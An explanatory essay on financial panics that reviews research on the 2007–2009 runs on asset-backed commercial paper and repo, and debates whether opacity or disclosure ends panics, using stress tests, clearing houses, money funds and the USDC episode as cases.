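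Holmstrom accepts that the causes of a run are hard to tell apart once it is under way, and claims only that the panic is consistent with debt becoming information-sensitive. The ABCP evidence supports a claim about that strong. Lenders had accepted the paper on its rating for years, and doubts about what programs held help explain why they became suspicious in August 2007. The suspicion spread so fast, and reached programs with few or no subprime mortgages, partly because so much debt had to be renewed every few days.

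### Who bore the losses

Very few of the lenders lost money. Acharya and colleagues searched for every program that failed to repay its paper between July 2007 and December 2008. They counted a program as having defaulted unless they found a statement that it had repaid everyone. They may therefore have overcounted defaults, but they still found that only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 defaulted.

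| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that went into default |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Credit (bank pays even if the assets default) | $204 billion | 0% |
| Extendible paper | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |

A lender who left a program with a liquidity guarantee would therefore have been repaid if they had stayed. This was much less certain in August 2007, when it was unclear whether the banks could pay or how far governments would support them. Lenders to SIVs and to programs with extendible paper had better reason to leave, and they left in greater numbers.

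The banks that had made the promises took most of the losses. Nobody published complete figures, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that programs lost 5 to 15 percent of the value of their assets. That would mean losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for the sponsors, most of them banks, and about $2 billion to $5 billion for outside investors. Some banks also paid without having promised to. Citigroup, the only American bank with a large SIV business, announced in December 2007 that it would support its SIVs.

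The banks had earned little for taking this risk. The few that reported their fees made about 0.1 percent a year on the amounts they guaranteed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding the usual capital would have cost another 0.4 percent, making the business unprofitable.

Bank shareholders seem to have noticed the exposure only when the run began. Acharya and colleagues compared the share prices of 88 large American and European banks. From January to July 2007, banks that sponsored a lot of ABCP did no worse than the others. In the three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose programs had issued paper equal to its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no programs. Over all of August, the difference was 2.3 points. Shareholders always have reason to study a bank closely, and the rating agencies had published reports on the programs and their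 guarantees for years.

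## The run on repo and the dispute over its size

A repo lender who begins to doubt a bond doesn't have to stop lending. The lender can renew the loan for a smaller amount against the same bond, which raises the haircut. If the bond is worth C and the loan is F, the haircut is

h = 1 − F / C

A dealer with $100 of bonds can borrow $100 against them at a zero haircut and $80 at a haircut of 20 percent. If the haircut rises from zero to 20 percent overnight, the dealer has to find $20 by morning, just as a bank does when a depositor withdraws $20.

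Dealers cover haircuts with their own money, so at a haircut of h, a dealer with E of its own can hold bonds worth at most E / h. With $5, it can hold $100 of bonds at a haircut of 5 percent, but only $25 at 20 percent. If the haircut rises from 5 to 20 percent, the dealer has to sell three quarters of its bonds unless it finds money elsewhere. If the sales push the price down by 2 percent, the dealer loses $2 and can keep only $15 of bonds with its remaining $3. Other dealers with the same bonds also lose money and may have to sell.

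In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* (2012), Gorton and Metrick argue that a run on repo, in which lenders demanded larger haircuts, turned losses on subprime mortgages into a general crisis. In their example for the whole American market, banks that could borrow $10 trillion through repos at a zero haircut would be $2 trillion short if the haircut rose to 20 percent.

The $2 trillion figure illustrates the mechanism but probably overstates the gap. The $10 trillion market includes loans against Treasury bonds, on which haircuts did not rise, and it counts some money more than once. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $100 from a dealer against a bond. The dealer borrows the $100 from a second dealer against the same bond, and the second dealer borrows it from a money fund. The three loans total $300, but the money fund supplied the only $100 that came from outside the chain. If every lender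 moves to a 20 percent haircut, total lending falls by $60, but only the hedge fund has to find money, and it needs $20.

Gorton and Metrick reply that the larger total is the relevant one in a run, because a dealer can't instantly get cash back from a hedge fund when the dealer's own lender wants to be repaid. This is a fair point about the first few days, but it doesn't make the lasting shortage any larger.

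### Haircuts at one dealer

Gorton and Metrick's haircuts come from one large dealer's trades with other dealers of good standing. They cover nine classes of collateral but not Treasuries. The table gives average haircuts, with January 2009 counted as part of 2008.

| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, BBB+ to A | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Corporate bonds, AA to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
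| Securities backed by car, credit-card or student loans, A to AAA | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Mortgage securities, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| Mortgage securities, below AA | 0% | 3.7% | 18.6% |
| Pools of company loans, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 18.7% |
| CDOs, AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| CDOs and pools of company loans without public prices | 0% | 10.5% | 57.3% |
| Subprime securities, and others without public prices | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |
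| Average of the nine | 0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average reached nearly 50 percent in late 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15. By then, lenders had stopped accepting the last three classes, and Gorton and Metrick count a refusal as a haircut of 100 percent. If all three classes were at 100 percent at the peak, refusals contributed 33 points to the average, most of its rise, and the other six classes had an average haircut of about 25 percent.

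Each class also has the same weight in the average, because nobody had data on how much of each kind of collateral dealers were using. If lenders had made few loans against CDOs to begin with, they would have withdrawn much less money by refusing CDOs as collateral than the average suggests.

The dates do not fit neatly with a sudden switch in 2007. Gorton and Metrick place the first run in August of that year, when banks began to charge each other much more for unsecured loans. The interest rate on a three-month loan exceeded the expected overnight rate by 0.13 percentage points on July 26, 0.40 on August 9 and 0.96 on September 10. Repo lenders also raised the extra interest they charged, from an average of 0.06 points in the first half of 2007 to 0.84 in the second. But Gorton and Metrick write that higher rates alone do not cause a systemic crisis, and that the run consists of the rise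 in haircuts. By that standard 2007 was mild, since an average haircut of 3.9 percent reduces a $1,000 loan by $39.

Until the summer of 2007, lenders applied the same haircuts to subprime securities and AAA corporate bonds. By the end of the year, they were demanding larger haircuts on the subprime securities. This looks like the start of the switch to scrutiny, but it didn't become a mass withdrawal for another year.

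The ranking gives some support to the information theory. In 2008, the average haircut was 17.1 percent on mortgage securities rated AA or AAA, but less than 1 percent on corporate bonds with much lower ratings. Lenders had evidently stopped accepting ratings without question, and they demanded the largest haircuts on collateral that was difficult to value. An outsider can assess a company from its accounts and share price much more easily than a pool of several thousand mortgages.

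### What moved with what

Gorton and Metrick also asked why trouble spread to bonds with no connection to housing. They collected 392 series of interest-rate spreads, mostly on securitized bonds but also on the debt of individual companies. A spread is the extra interest investors require over a benchmark rate, and it rises when a bond's price falls. For each series, they tested whether weekly changes in the spread were correlated with changes in the BBB subprime index or in the interest banks charged each other.

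About two thirds of the 176 American securitized series without subprime loans rose and fell with the interbank rate. The subprime index predicted changes in spreads no better than noise. Gorton and Metrick conclude that the trouble spread through fears about the banks rather than news about mortgages.

Repo rates also followed the interbank rate in all five classes of collateral that Gorton and Metrick could test. Haircuts followed neither the interbank rate nor the subprime index. In three of the five classes, haircuts rose before the collateral's price became more volatile. Gorton and Metrick measured this volatility by how much the collateral's spread moved over the following four weeks.

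Gorton and Metrick acknowledge that these results are correlations, since they had no model of the repo market that could separate cause from effect. Fear for the banks could have reduced the price of credit-card bonds, or a fall in the value of everything banks owned could have caused the fear. They think a run requires doubts about both borrowers and collateral, and accept that the two kinds of doubt arose together and can't be separated. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe shocks that "led to" higher haircuts.

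The link with volatility fits the model of Dang and colleagues, in which lenders cut their loans after bad news. But a lender who never thought about investigating anything would also demand a 10 percent haircut, as a normal precaution, if a bond's price might fall by 10 percent before the lender could sell it.

### The lenders who could be counted

Haircuts are a term of the loan and don't show how much was lent. In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) set out to measure the amounts. They studied the tri-party market, in which a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender, holds the collateral and checks that there is enough of it. Money funds used this market because many of them were not equipped to handle and value securities themselves. In the rest of the repo market, called the bilateral market, dealers mostly trade directly with one another and with hedge funds.

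Krishnamurthy and colleagues collected data on about 16,000 repos from the regulatory filings of the 20 largest money fund families. They added survey data on securities lenders, which lend bonds and shares to short sellers and invest the cash collateral they receive. Together, money funds and securities lenders provided more than half of the repo money that came from outside dealers and hedge funds.

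The table shows how much short-term money was funding private asset-backed securities, those without an agency guarantee. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Source of funding | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCP | 1,173 | 511 | −662 |
| Securities that money funds and securities lenders owned outright | 745 | 175 | −570 |
| Repo from money funds and securities lenders | 196 | 14 | −182 |

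Repo against these securities almost disappeared, as Gorton and Metrick had inferred. But it had funded only about 4 percent of the $5.2 trillion of these securities outstanding, and its disappearance accounted for 13 percent of the total loss of short-term funding. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that a run on repo happened but was not central to the collapse.

Of the $182 billion, $151 billion depends on an assumption. The survey of securities lenders combined asset-backed securities with corporate bonds, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues assumed that the lenders accepted the two in the same proportions as they bought them. The ABCP figure overstates the funding of securities, since about half of what the programs held was loans. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the ranking.

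A small withdrawal can still do great harm if it falls on a few important firms. Just before the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, private collateral backed nearly half of what Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup borrowed from money funds through repos. The share was close to zero for Barclays and Société Générale. The dealers with the most private collateral later borrowed the most from the Federal Reserve. But those dealers may also have been weak for other reasons, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't claim to know how much of their trouble came from repo.

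The lenders' choices also suggest that they worried more about the collateral than about the dealers. By late 2008, money funds had stopped lending against private collateral to practically every dealer, but they were lending most dealers more than before against Treasuries and agency securities. They would have been less willing to do that if they had feared the dealers would fail. The comparison leaves out Bear Stearns and Lehman, though, because neither was still borrowing by the end of the period.

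The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body, objects more broadly that Gorton and Metrick's haircuts cover the most complex collateral, while most American repo used Treasuries and agency securities. In Europe, government bonds made up about 80 percent of repo collateral, and only 18 percent of outstanding contracts in June 2007 had a term of one day. ICMA is not neutral, since Gorton and Metrick's work had encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts, and it overlooks the two classes of corporate bonds in their data. But its main objection is sound, because one cannot multiply the haircut on a CDO by the size of the whole repo market.

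### Staying on worse terms, or leaving

Money funds hardly raised their haircuts. Average tri-party haircuts on private asset-backed securities and corporate bonds rose from 3 to 4 percent in 2007 to 5 to 7 percent by 2010. In Gorton and Metrick's bilateral data, haircuts on some collateral rose from zero to more than 50 percent.

Part of this contrast comes from how the two groups of researchers measured haircuts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could average haircuts only on loans that money funds made. The funds made no repo loans against private asset-backed securities from late 2008 to late 2009, so the line for that collateral has a gap. Gorton and Metrick would have recorded a 100 percent haircut for that period. The average haircuts therefore don't reflect the money funds' complete withdrawal from this collateral.

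But the contrast isn't only a matter of counting, because haircuts rose far more in the bilateral market than in the tri-party market even on collateral that bilateral lenders still accepted. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point to an explanation by Antoine Martin, David Skeie and Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden. Two dealers in the bilateral market agree on a haircut for each trade, so they can raise it a little every day. Tri-party borrowers and lenders set haircuts in agreements with the clearing bank and seldom revise them. An uneasy tri-party lender therefore can't easily ask for a few points more the same day, but can decline to lend.

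Money funds had another reason to leave, which was that a haircut protects a lender against loss but not delay. If a dealer failed, a fund with a haircut of 50 percent would still own bonds it couldn't sell quickly, while its customers could ask for their cash the same day. No one knew exactly how the clearing banks would handle a large dealer's default. An official task force, quoted by ICMA, observed that some tri-party investors seemed to prefer to stop financing a dealer rather than ask for more collateral.

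In Dang and colleagues' model, the borrower can always offer a smaller loan that the lender has no reason to investigate. That requires loan terms that can change as fast as the news. If the terms are fixed, the lender can only lend on the old terms or not lend at all, so a gradual loss of confidence can end in an abrupt withdrawal.

*Repo Runs* (Copeland, Martin and Walker, 2011) presents evidence suggesting that no system-wide run occurred in the tri-party market. It links the sharp falls in tri-party funding to the problems at Bear Stearns and Lehman. So tri-party lenders withdrew in two ways, by refusing one kind of collateral from nearly everyone and by ceasing to fund these two borrowers.

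### The lenders nobody had counted

Gorton and Metrick took their haircut data from the bilateral market, where hedge funds and offshore institutions lend without reporting to any American regulator. They never claimed that money funds led the run.

*The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (Gorton, Laarits and Metrick, 2018) looked for evidence of that market in the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Suppose a dealer has borrowed $100 against a $100 bond and the haircut rises to 10 percent, so the bond now secures only $90. The dealer can sell the bond, or borrow against it at the Fed and repay the old lender. The Fed's own haircuts were low and hardly changed, so its loans became more attractive whenever private haircuts rose. If there was a run, the collateral whose private haircuts rose most should have turned up at the Fed.

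The Fed published the collateral each bank had pledged at three facilities. One auctioned cash to deposit-taking banks, another lent Treasuries to dealers in exchange for less liquid bonds, and the third lent dealers cash overnight. Gorton and colleagues compared changes in how much each bank borrowed against each kind of collateral with changes in the bilateral haircut. They controlled for the bank's share price, the cost of insuring its debt and general fear about banks.

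After Lehman's failure, the expected link between higher haircuts and more borrowing was strongest at the facility that lent Treasuries. A rise of 10 percentage points in the haircut on a type of collateral went with extra borrowing of about 0.23 percent of a dealer's total assets, which would be $2.5 billion in a week for Goldman Sachs. The link was weaker at the cash auctions and not statistically significant at the overnight facility. Before Lehman's failure, the link did not appear at any of the three.

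This is better evidence that dealers moved collateral in response to haircuts than of how much they moved. About half of the collateral at the facility with the strongest result was agency mortgage securities, on which money funds had not raised haircuts. The Fed also began to accept a wider range of bonds in mid-September 2008, just as haircuts jumped, so dealers may have pledged some of the new collateral because it had become eligible.

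In *Who Ran on Repo?*, Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) tried to measure unreported repo lending by subtracting reported lending from reported borrowing. Borrowers were mostly banks and dealers, who report what they owe, but many lenders report nothing. The official accounts therefore show more repo borrowing than lending, and statisticians record the difference as a discrepancy. In mid-2007 the discrepancy was $632 billion, more than any identified group of lenders had provided. By early 2009 it was $63 billion. Reported lending from abroad fell from $519 billion to $53 billion, while lending by money funds rose from $435 billion to $578 billion. Overall, banks and dealers lost $914 billion of net repo funding, over half of what they had.

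A researcher who looked only at money funds would therefore have seen repo lending grow during the crisis. But a residual doesn't show who the lenders were, what collateral they held or why they left, and it includes every error in the other figures. Gorton and colleagues use a dealer survey from 2004 to argue that many of the lenders were hedge funds and foreign institutions. In that survey, the bilateral market was nearly three times the size of the tri-party market, though some repos may have been counted twice. ICMA, however, thought tri-party might be almost two thirds of the whole.

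Copeland and Martin (2021), in *Repo Over the Financial Crisis*, finally obtained figures for both the bilateral and tri-party markets, though only from July 2008 onward. Bilateral repo made up slightly more than half of the largest dealers' total. These dealers' repo borrowing fell from an average of $4.65 trillion in the weeks before Lehman's failure to $3.85 trillion in the last months of 2008, and bilateral repo fell much more than tri-party repo. This supports Gorton and Metrick's claim that the tri-party market gave a misleading picture.

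Surprisingly, about $470 billion of the $800 billion fall was in repo backed by Treasuries, which nobody needed to investigate. Bilateral repo against Treasuries dropped by $562 billion, while Treasury repo in the parts of the market that dealers used only for funding grew by $93 billion.

Copeland and Martin explain this by repo's other use, which is to borrow securities. Dealers often use the bilateral market to borrow a specific Treasury bond that a client wants, and the largest dealers did much less of this business after Lehman failed. If clients had been leaving risky dealers, bilateral repo should have fallen most at the dealers whose debt had the largest rise in insurance costs. Copeland and Martin found no such relationship among the 13 surviving dealers they could test.

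Bilateral repo against everything else in their survey fell by about $155 billion. Lenders' doubts about collateral could explain that part of the decline, but it is far smaller than the headline figure. The survey leaves out shares and some other securities. Copeland and Martin also needed tri-party records to work out the bilateral share, and those records begin only in July 2008, after the fall of Bear Stearns. Their breakdown therefore misses the first year of the crisis, and the full size of the run remains unknown.

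The order of events is clearer. According to Gorton, Metrick and Ross's figures, dealers' total repo borrowing peaked at more than $3.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2007 and stayed near that level for another year. They suggest that dealers who could no longer borrow without collateral turned to repo. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that repo against private asset-backed securities kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed.

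During those months, money funds were withdrawing from ABCP programs but still accepting private asset-backed securities as collateral for loans to dealers. A repo gave them more protection than many ABCP programs could: a dealer's promise to pay, a bond to sell if the dealer failed, and a haircut of 3 or 4 percent. Doubts about the same kind of asset ended lending to ABCP programs in August 2007 but did not end repo lending until 2008.

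## How panics ended, and whether disclosure helped

In Holmstrom's view, a panic ends when lenders again have no reason to ask questions about the collateral behind their loans. That takes more collateral, or a guarantee from someone who can pay. He thinks publishing facts about the collateral is usually the wrong remedy.

In the fall of 2008, the US government planned to spend its emergency fund on banks' bad mortgage assets. At the time, Holmstrom thought this was a mistake. For the plan to work, enough people would have had to believe that the banks had sold all their bad assets, and anyone who saw a bank sell its worst securities might have doubted the ones it kept. There was also no working market to set prices for the purchases. The government put capital into the largest banks instead.

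In the earlier example of a $1 million loan, inspecting the collateral was worth $10,000 after bad news and cost $5,000. If someone reliable now promises to cover 60 percent of any loss, inspection saves the lender only $400,000 on one loan in a hundred, or an average of $4,000 per loan. That is less than the inspection costs, so the lender stops inspecting, even though nobody has learned which collateral is bad.

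If the government also publishes data that let an expert inspect the collateral for $2,000, inspection becomes profitable again, and the guarantee must cover at least 80 percent of the loss to prevent it. Publishing data alone solves the problem only if the data are complete enough to leave experts nothing to find.

Iorgova and Ross (2022), in *Investor Information and Bank Instability During the European Debt Crisis*, apply similar reasoning to a bank whose books outsiders can't see. New depositors have a reason to investigate if the bank needs to raise more than γ/d from them. This is the earlier limit L = γ/q, the cost of investigating divided by the chance of a loss, with the depositors' own estimate d in place of q. They base d partly on the past record of such investments and partly on the market prices of similar securities, such as the subprime indexes. In a crisis, market prices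 usually imply a higher chance of failure, because they also fall when buyers are short of cash.

Suppose depositors estimate 1 percent from the record and 5 percent from market prices, and give the two equal weight, so that d is 3 percent. If investigating costs $6 million, the bank can raise up to $200 million without prompting anyone to investigate. A guarantee that persuades depositors to ignore market prices lowers d to 1 percent and raises the limit to $600 million. Buying the traded securities to support their prices also lowers d. A government can instead try to raise γ. In September 2008, for example, American regulators banned short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in the shares of 797 financial companies.

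### Secrets kept on purpose

Holmstrom compares De Beers's sealed envelopes of diamonds with wholesale auctions of used cars. Dealers can look at the outside of a car beforehand, but they can't open the doors or the hood. Once the car comes up for sale, they have about a minute and a half for everything, including the bidding. That speed gives a dealer who is good at reading service records little chance to use that skill against the others.

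*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) argues that banks hide the details of their loans for a related reason, which is to get people to accept bank debt at face value. The argument builds on a 1971 result by Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose a hundred families each own a $200,000 house, and one of the houses will burn down next year. If nobody knows which, every family can pay $2,000 into a fund to rebuild it. If everyone learns in advance which house it will be, the other 99 families have no reason to pay, so the news destroys the insurance without saving the house.

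Bank depositors insure each other in a similar way. Someone deposits money, the bank lends it to a firm, and the depositor then needs cash before the firm repays. The bank can pay them with money from a new depositor. But if the new depositor can find out that the loan is going bad, they will stay away, and the first depositor will go without the cash. If neither depositor can find out, the new one still deposits and the two share the risk.

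Hirshleifer's result holds only if nobody can do anything useful with the news. A family that knew its house was in danger might repair the wiring. A depositor who knew that a bank was lending badly might choose a better bank, and a supervisor might stop the lending. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for loans a bank has already made than for loans it is about to make.

### Clearing houses

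American bankers combined secrecy with a guarantee long before economists had a theory of it. In the 19th century, the banks of a city often belonged to a clearing house, a private association that settled checks among its members. The clearing house normally required members to publish their accounts in the newspapers, but forbade it during a panic.

At the same time, the clearing house issued loan certificates, which member banks could get in exchange for doubtful assets. All the members were jointly responsible for the certificates, and the clearing house did not reveal which banks had borrowed. Depositors no longer needed to know whether their own bank was sound, as long as the city's banks were sound as a group.

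Once the certificates traded at face value again, the clearing house made each bank responsible for its own debts and resumed publishing the banks' accounts. Holmstrom cites Gary Gorton and Donald Mullineaux's argument that this separation gave banks and depositors better reasons to monitor. He adds that nobody could have rescued a permanent pool if it had suffered a run, and that the first separate bank to fail served as a warning. The bankers who ran the system evidently saw secrecy as an emergency measure.

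Since the pooling and the secrecy came together, we can't tell from these panics how much each contributed. A difference between regulators in 1933 makes the two effects easier to separate. After President Roosevelt closed the country's banks for several days, New York's state regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks, while national regulators kept publishing those of national banks. Haelim Anderson and Adam Copeland compared the two groups in a study that Dang and colleagues describe, and found that the state banks gained deposits. Depositors did not take the missing balance sheets as a sign of trouble. However, the government had just allowed banks to reopen only if it judged them sound, so depositors already had an official assurance. The Federal Reserve likewise kept borrowers' names secret when it lent against collateral in 2008.

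### Two kinds of stress test

In a bank stress test, supervisors estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. The United States used one in 2009 to end a panic. The Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and published each one's results in May. Ten of them needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors.

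Holmstrom accepts that some openness was necessary here, because the public had to be convinced that the new capital was enough. But this openness was meant to end the questions rather than help investors do their own valuations.

Iorgova and Ross tried to measure whether the test did this, using the price of insuring companies' debt through credit default swaps. They treated large differences between banks' prices as a sign that investors were telling the banks apart. Their measure is the standard deviation of these prices across financial companies, divided by the standard deviation across other companies. In Europe, it averaged about 0.6 in 2006 and reached 5.6 in October 2008.

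They then compared unexpected daily changes in this ratio over the five days after an event with those on other days. The US ratio fell by an extra 5.4 percent a day after the government announced the test and by an extra 12.1 percent a day after the American results came out. Iorgova and Ross put the total fall after the results at about 60 percent, which is the sum of the daily figures, but compounding them gives a little under 50 percent.

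The European test of July 2011 turned out very differently. The European Banking Authority tested 90 banks and found eight short of capital, by only €2.5 billion in total. The test did not consider a Greek default, the event investors feared most, but the authority published detailed figures on the banks' holdings so that investors could work out the effects of a default themselves. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, but governments had to rescue it within three months. Holmstrom concludes that the disclosure did nothing to calm markets and may have contributed to the later rise in European governments' borrowing costs.

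The 2011 test left out the most important danger and had too little new capital behind it. Either fault alone might have made it fail, so its failure is weak evidence that disclosure itself did harm. Iorgova and Ross's estimates for the European tests of 2010 and 2012 are also mixed. The table shows the extra daily change in their ratio. The periphery is Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and the core excludes the United Kingdom.

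| Test | Periphery | Core | All of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −3.9% | +1.9% | −2.3% |
| 2012 | −3.7% | +9.8% | −2.1% |

Iorgova and Ross state in their abstract that the early European tests increased the production of information, but this is true only of the core countries. In the periphery, where the banks were in most trouble, the ratio fell. The European Central Bank (ECB) announced three-year loans to banks at the same time as the 2012 test, so the test may not have caused either change.

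Their results for capital are also less clear than the theory would suggest. Capital injections reduced the ratio on average across all the countries, but had no significant effect in the United States or the United Kingdom taken separately. Many rescue measures came within days of each other in the fall of 2008, so a five-day window can't separate their effects.

Like the scatter in subprime bond prices, the ratio can also reflect differences that everyone already knows about. A government guarantee will bring the prices together however much investors know. The sharp fall in May 2009 therefore shows that differences between banks had come to matter less, as Holmstrom's account requires, but it does not necessarily show that investors had stopped examining the banks.

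### A promise without a number

In July 2012, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" but did not explain how. Holmstrom thinks the vagueness helped, because investors can put the size of a rescue fund into a spreadsheet and disagree about whether it is enough, but they can't do this with an open-ended promise. Investors also believed that Germany supported the promise and that there would therefore be enough collateral, although no one knew how much.

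The timing fits this explanation only in part. *Investor Information Acquisition and Money Market Fund Risk Rebalancing* (Gallagher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) reports that the credit risk of European banks, as measured by the cost of insuring their debt, stayed high until September 2012, when the ECB announced that it would buy unlimited amounts of troubled countries' bonds. Investors may have been waiting to hear how the ECB would keep its promise. But the program still had no upper limit that they could use in their calculations, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under it.

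### Eight percent of the reserves

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually a dollar. Circle issues one called USDC and backs it with cash and short-term government debt. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and that night Circle announced that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was on deposit there.

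The disclosure was unusually precise. Holders could calculate that 8.25 percent of the reserves were at risk, and that each USDC coin would be backed by almost 92 cents even if the whole deposit was lost. The price still fell to about 87 cents the next day.

The coin could fall below 92 cents partly because early redeemers get a full dollar. If holders of 15 billion coins had redeemed them first, and the bank deposit had been worthless, $21.7 billion would have remained for the other 25 billion coins, or about 87 cents each. Banks were also closed for the weekend, so holders who wanted dollars at once had to sell to someone else at whatever price they could get. Some may also have worried about Circle's other banks.

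On Sunday evening, the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and on Monday USDC was trading close to a dollar again. Circle's accurate figure for its deposits there had not stopped the price from falling below the worst-case value, and the guarantee restored the price, much as Holmstrom would expect. But Circle had already named Silicon Valley Bank as one of its banks, so if it had refused to say how much it kept there, holders could have feared for a much larger part of the reserves.

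### Who looked in 2011

In the study described earlier, Gallagher and colleagues found that visits to American money funds' filings rose during the euro crisis. They also tracked what investors and fund managers did next. On June 15, 2011, Moody's announced that it might downgrade several French banks because of their exposure to Greece. Between June 8 and July 5, investors withdrew $113 billion from prime funds, which lend to companies and banks. That was about a tenth of the funds' assets.

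From late 2010, the funds had to file a full list of their holdings every month. Gallagher and colleagues combined these lists with estimates of each borrower's chance of default to calculate the expected loss on every fund's portfolio. They also knew what share of each fund belonged to genuine institutions rather than to brokers' accounts that pool many households' money. They counted visits to the filings, excluding automated ones.

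In the funds with the most institutional money, monthly views rose from about 16 per 10,000 accounts before the crisis to 189 at the peak. Views in the other funds started at around one per 10,000 accounts and rose by much less.

The investors who looked seem to have acted on what they found. Among share classes held mostly by institutions, those with high credit risk lost about 12 percent of their assets to withdrawals in the two weeks after the Moody's announcement, while those with low risk had no net withdrawals. Risk made no clear difference to withdrawals from funds with fewer institutions. It had also made no difference to institutions in the months before June.

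Even institutions paid attention to only some risks. Share classes held mainly by institutions lost about 4.5 percentage points more of their assets when their European risk was near the top of the range than when it was near the bottom. The same amount of risk from borrowers elsewhere had no detectable effect. In the second half of 2011, news coverage of European borrowers was two to three times its 2010 average, and investors appear to have checked for the risks they had been reading about.

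Fund managers lent less, and for shorter terms, to practically every European borrower, including those whose chance of default stayed low. They cut lending more to riskier European borrowers, but maintained or increased it to equally risky borrowers in other regions. Investors' scrutiny of individual funds therefore led the funds to do something closer to avoiding the whole region than to assessing each borrower.

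This is some of the best evidence that debt can switch from information-insensitive to information-sensitive, because it records people looking at the holdings. But even at the peak there were fewer than two views for every hundred accounts, although investors could also have read the holdings elsewhere. Gallagher and colleagues also do not try to separate managers' fear of investigation from their fear that investors would race each other to withdraw.

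Publishing holdings does not guarantee that anyone will read them, either. Gallagher and colleagues quote Peter Crane, who runs a money-fund data firm, about the Reserve Primary Fund. In September 2008, the fund was posting its full portfolio online every day, including its Lehman debt. Lehman's shares had already lost 95 percent of their value, yet large institutions left their money in the fund over the weekend when Lehman failed.

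### Good news for strong banks, bad news for weak ones

Brancati and Macchiavelli (2019), in *The information sensitivity of debt in good and bad times*, asked whether better information makes banks safer. They compared the cost of insuring a bank's debt with analysts' forecasts of its profits, and treated information about a bank as precise when those forecasts were close together. At the start of the crisis, more analysts followed banks, and their forecasts moved closer together.

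In bad times, a change in the average forecast had a larger effect on a bank's default risk when information was precise. For banks that analysts expected to do poorly, greater precision also raised default risk directly. Both effects were weak in good times.

*Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Macchiavelli, 2015) gives the sizes of these effects in an earlier version of the study, which covered about 190 banks from 2005 to 2012. A given change in the forecast affected default risk 2.5 times as much when information was precise. When the forecast was bad, a typical increase in agreement among analysts added 1.04 to 2.01 percentage points to the annual cost of insuring the bank's debt.

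That version relies on lenders watching each other rather than on adverse selection. A lender who receives a vague bad report may think others have heard something better. If the report is precise, the lender can be fairly sure the others have heard the same thing and are likely to leave. The finding that information matters more in bad times fits both theories.

Macchiavelli concludes that governments should favor opacity during a crisis. But in the model behind the study, precise information makes a bank safer if the news about it is good enough. Opacity would then protect weak banks partly at the expense of strong ones, which could otherwise prove they were sound.

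### Opening up the collateral

Regulators also tried disclosure after the worst of the crisis had passed. In January 2013, the ECB began requiring detailed data on every loan behind the mortgage securities it accepted as collateral. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which Karthik Balakrishnan, Aytekin Ertan and Yun Lee measured the liquidity of 1,930 tranches by how often each one traded. Liquidity fell by 7.9 percent for senior tranches and rose by 5.0 percent for riskier ones. The very safest tranches were unaffected.

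The information theory predicts this pattern quite well. Buyers of risky tranches had always needed to study the loans, and the new data made that easier. Buyers of senior tranches now had to worry that someone else was using the data better than they were. The disclosure harmed liquidity where a tranche's investors differed widely in experience, but not where their experience was similar, which is consistent with this explanation.

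From 2002, dealers in American corporate bonds had to report their trades publicly. Researchers found that this either improved liquidity or left it unchanged among bonds rated BBB, which are fairly sensitive to information.

Partial disclosure may sometimes be worse than full disclosure or none. *Opacity liquidity and disclosure requirements* (2021) models an asset that is easy to trade when it is so opaque that nobody investigates it. At intermediate levels of opacity, investors always investigate and sellers face adverse selection. The paper finds a similar pattern among US companies, where shares with moderate disagreement among analysts cost the most to trade, though it does not present this as a full test.

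The largest experiment was a 2014 reform of American money market funds. It required prime funds for institutions to let their share price move with the value of their assets instead of fixing it at $1, and it introduced withdrawal fees and limits for bad times. More than $1 trillion left prime funds, and funds that hold government debt went from 33 to 76 percent of money fund assets. One study estimated that institutions were willing to give up 0.28 percentage points of yield a year for a fund that still worked like cash.

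Dang and colleagues say that both policies backfired, which is true if the goal was to keep senior tranches and prime funds as easy to trade as before. But the money fund reform combined openness with limits on withdrawals, and investors may have disliked the limits more. Holmstrom's own judgment is also more cautious. Opacity served the funds' purposes but was not necessarily good for society, and making the funds less like money may be a reason for openness.

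### The case for asking questions

Opacity can let risk grow unnoticed. Holmstrom acknowledges that everything that makes debt easy to trade in good times "pushes risk into the tail", and that lenders have little incentive to worry about a panic. The planner in *Collateral Crises* would accept an occasional crisis in return for more lending, but only because every project in that model is worth funding.

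Banks may also choose more opacity than is good for others. In the model in *The Hidden Costs of Strategic Opacity*, banks hold excessively interconnected portfolios to make investors' information harder to use, which can lower welfare and make crises more likely.

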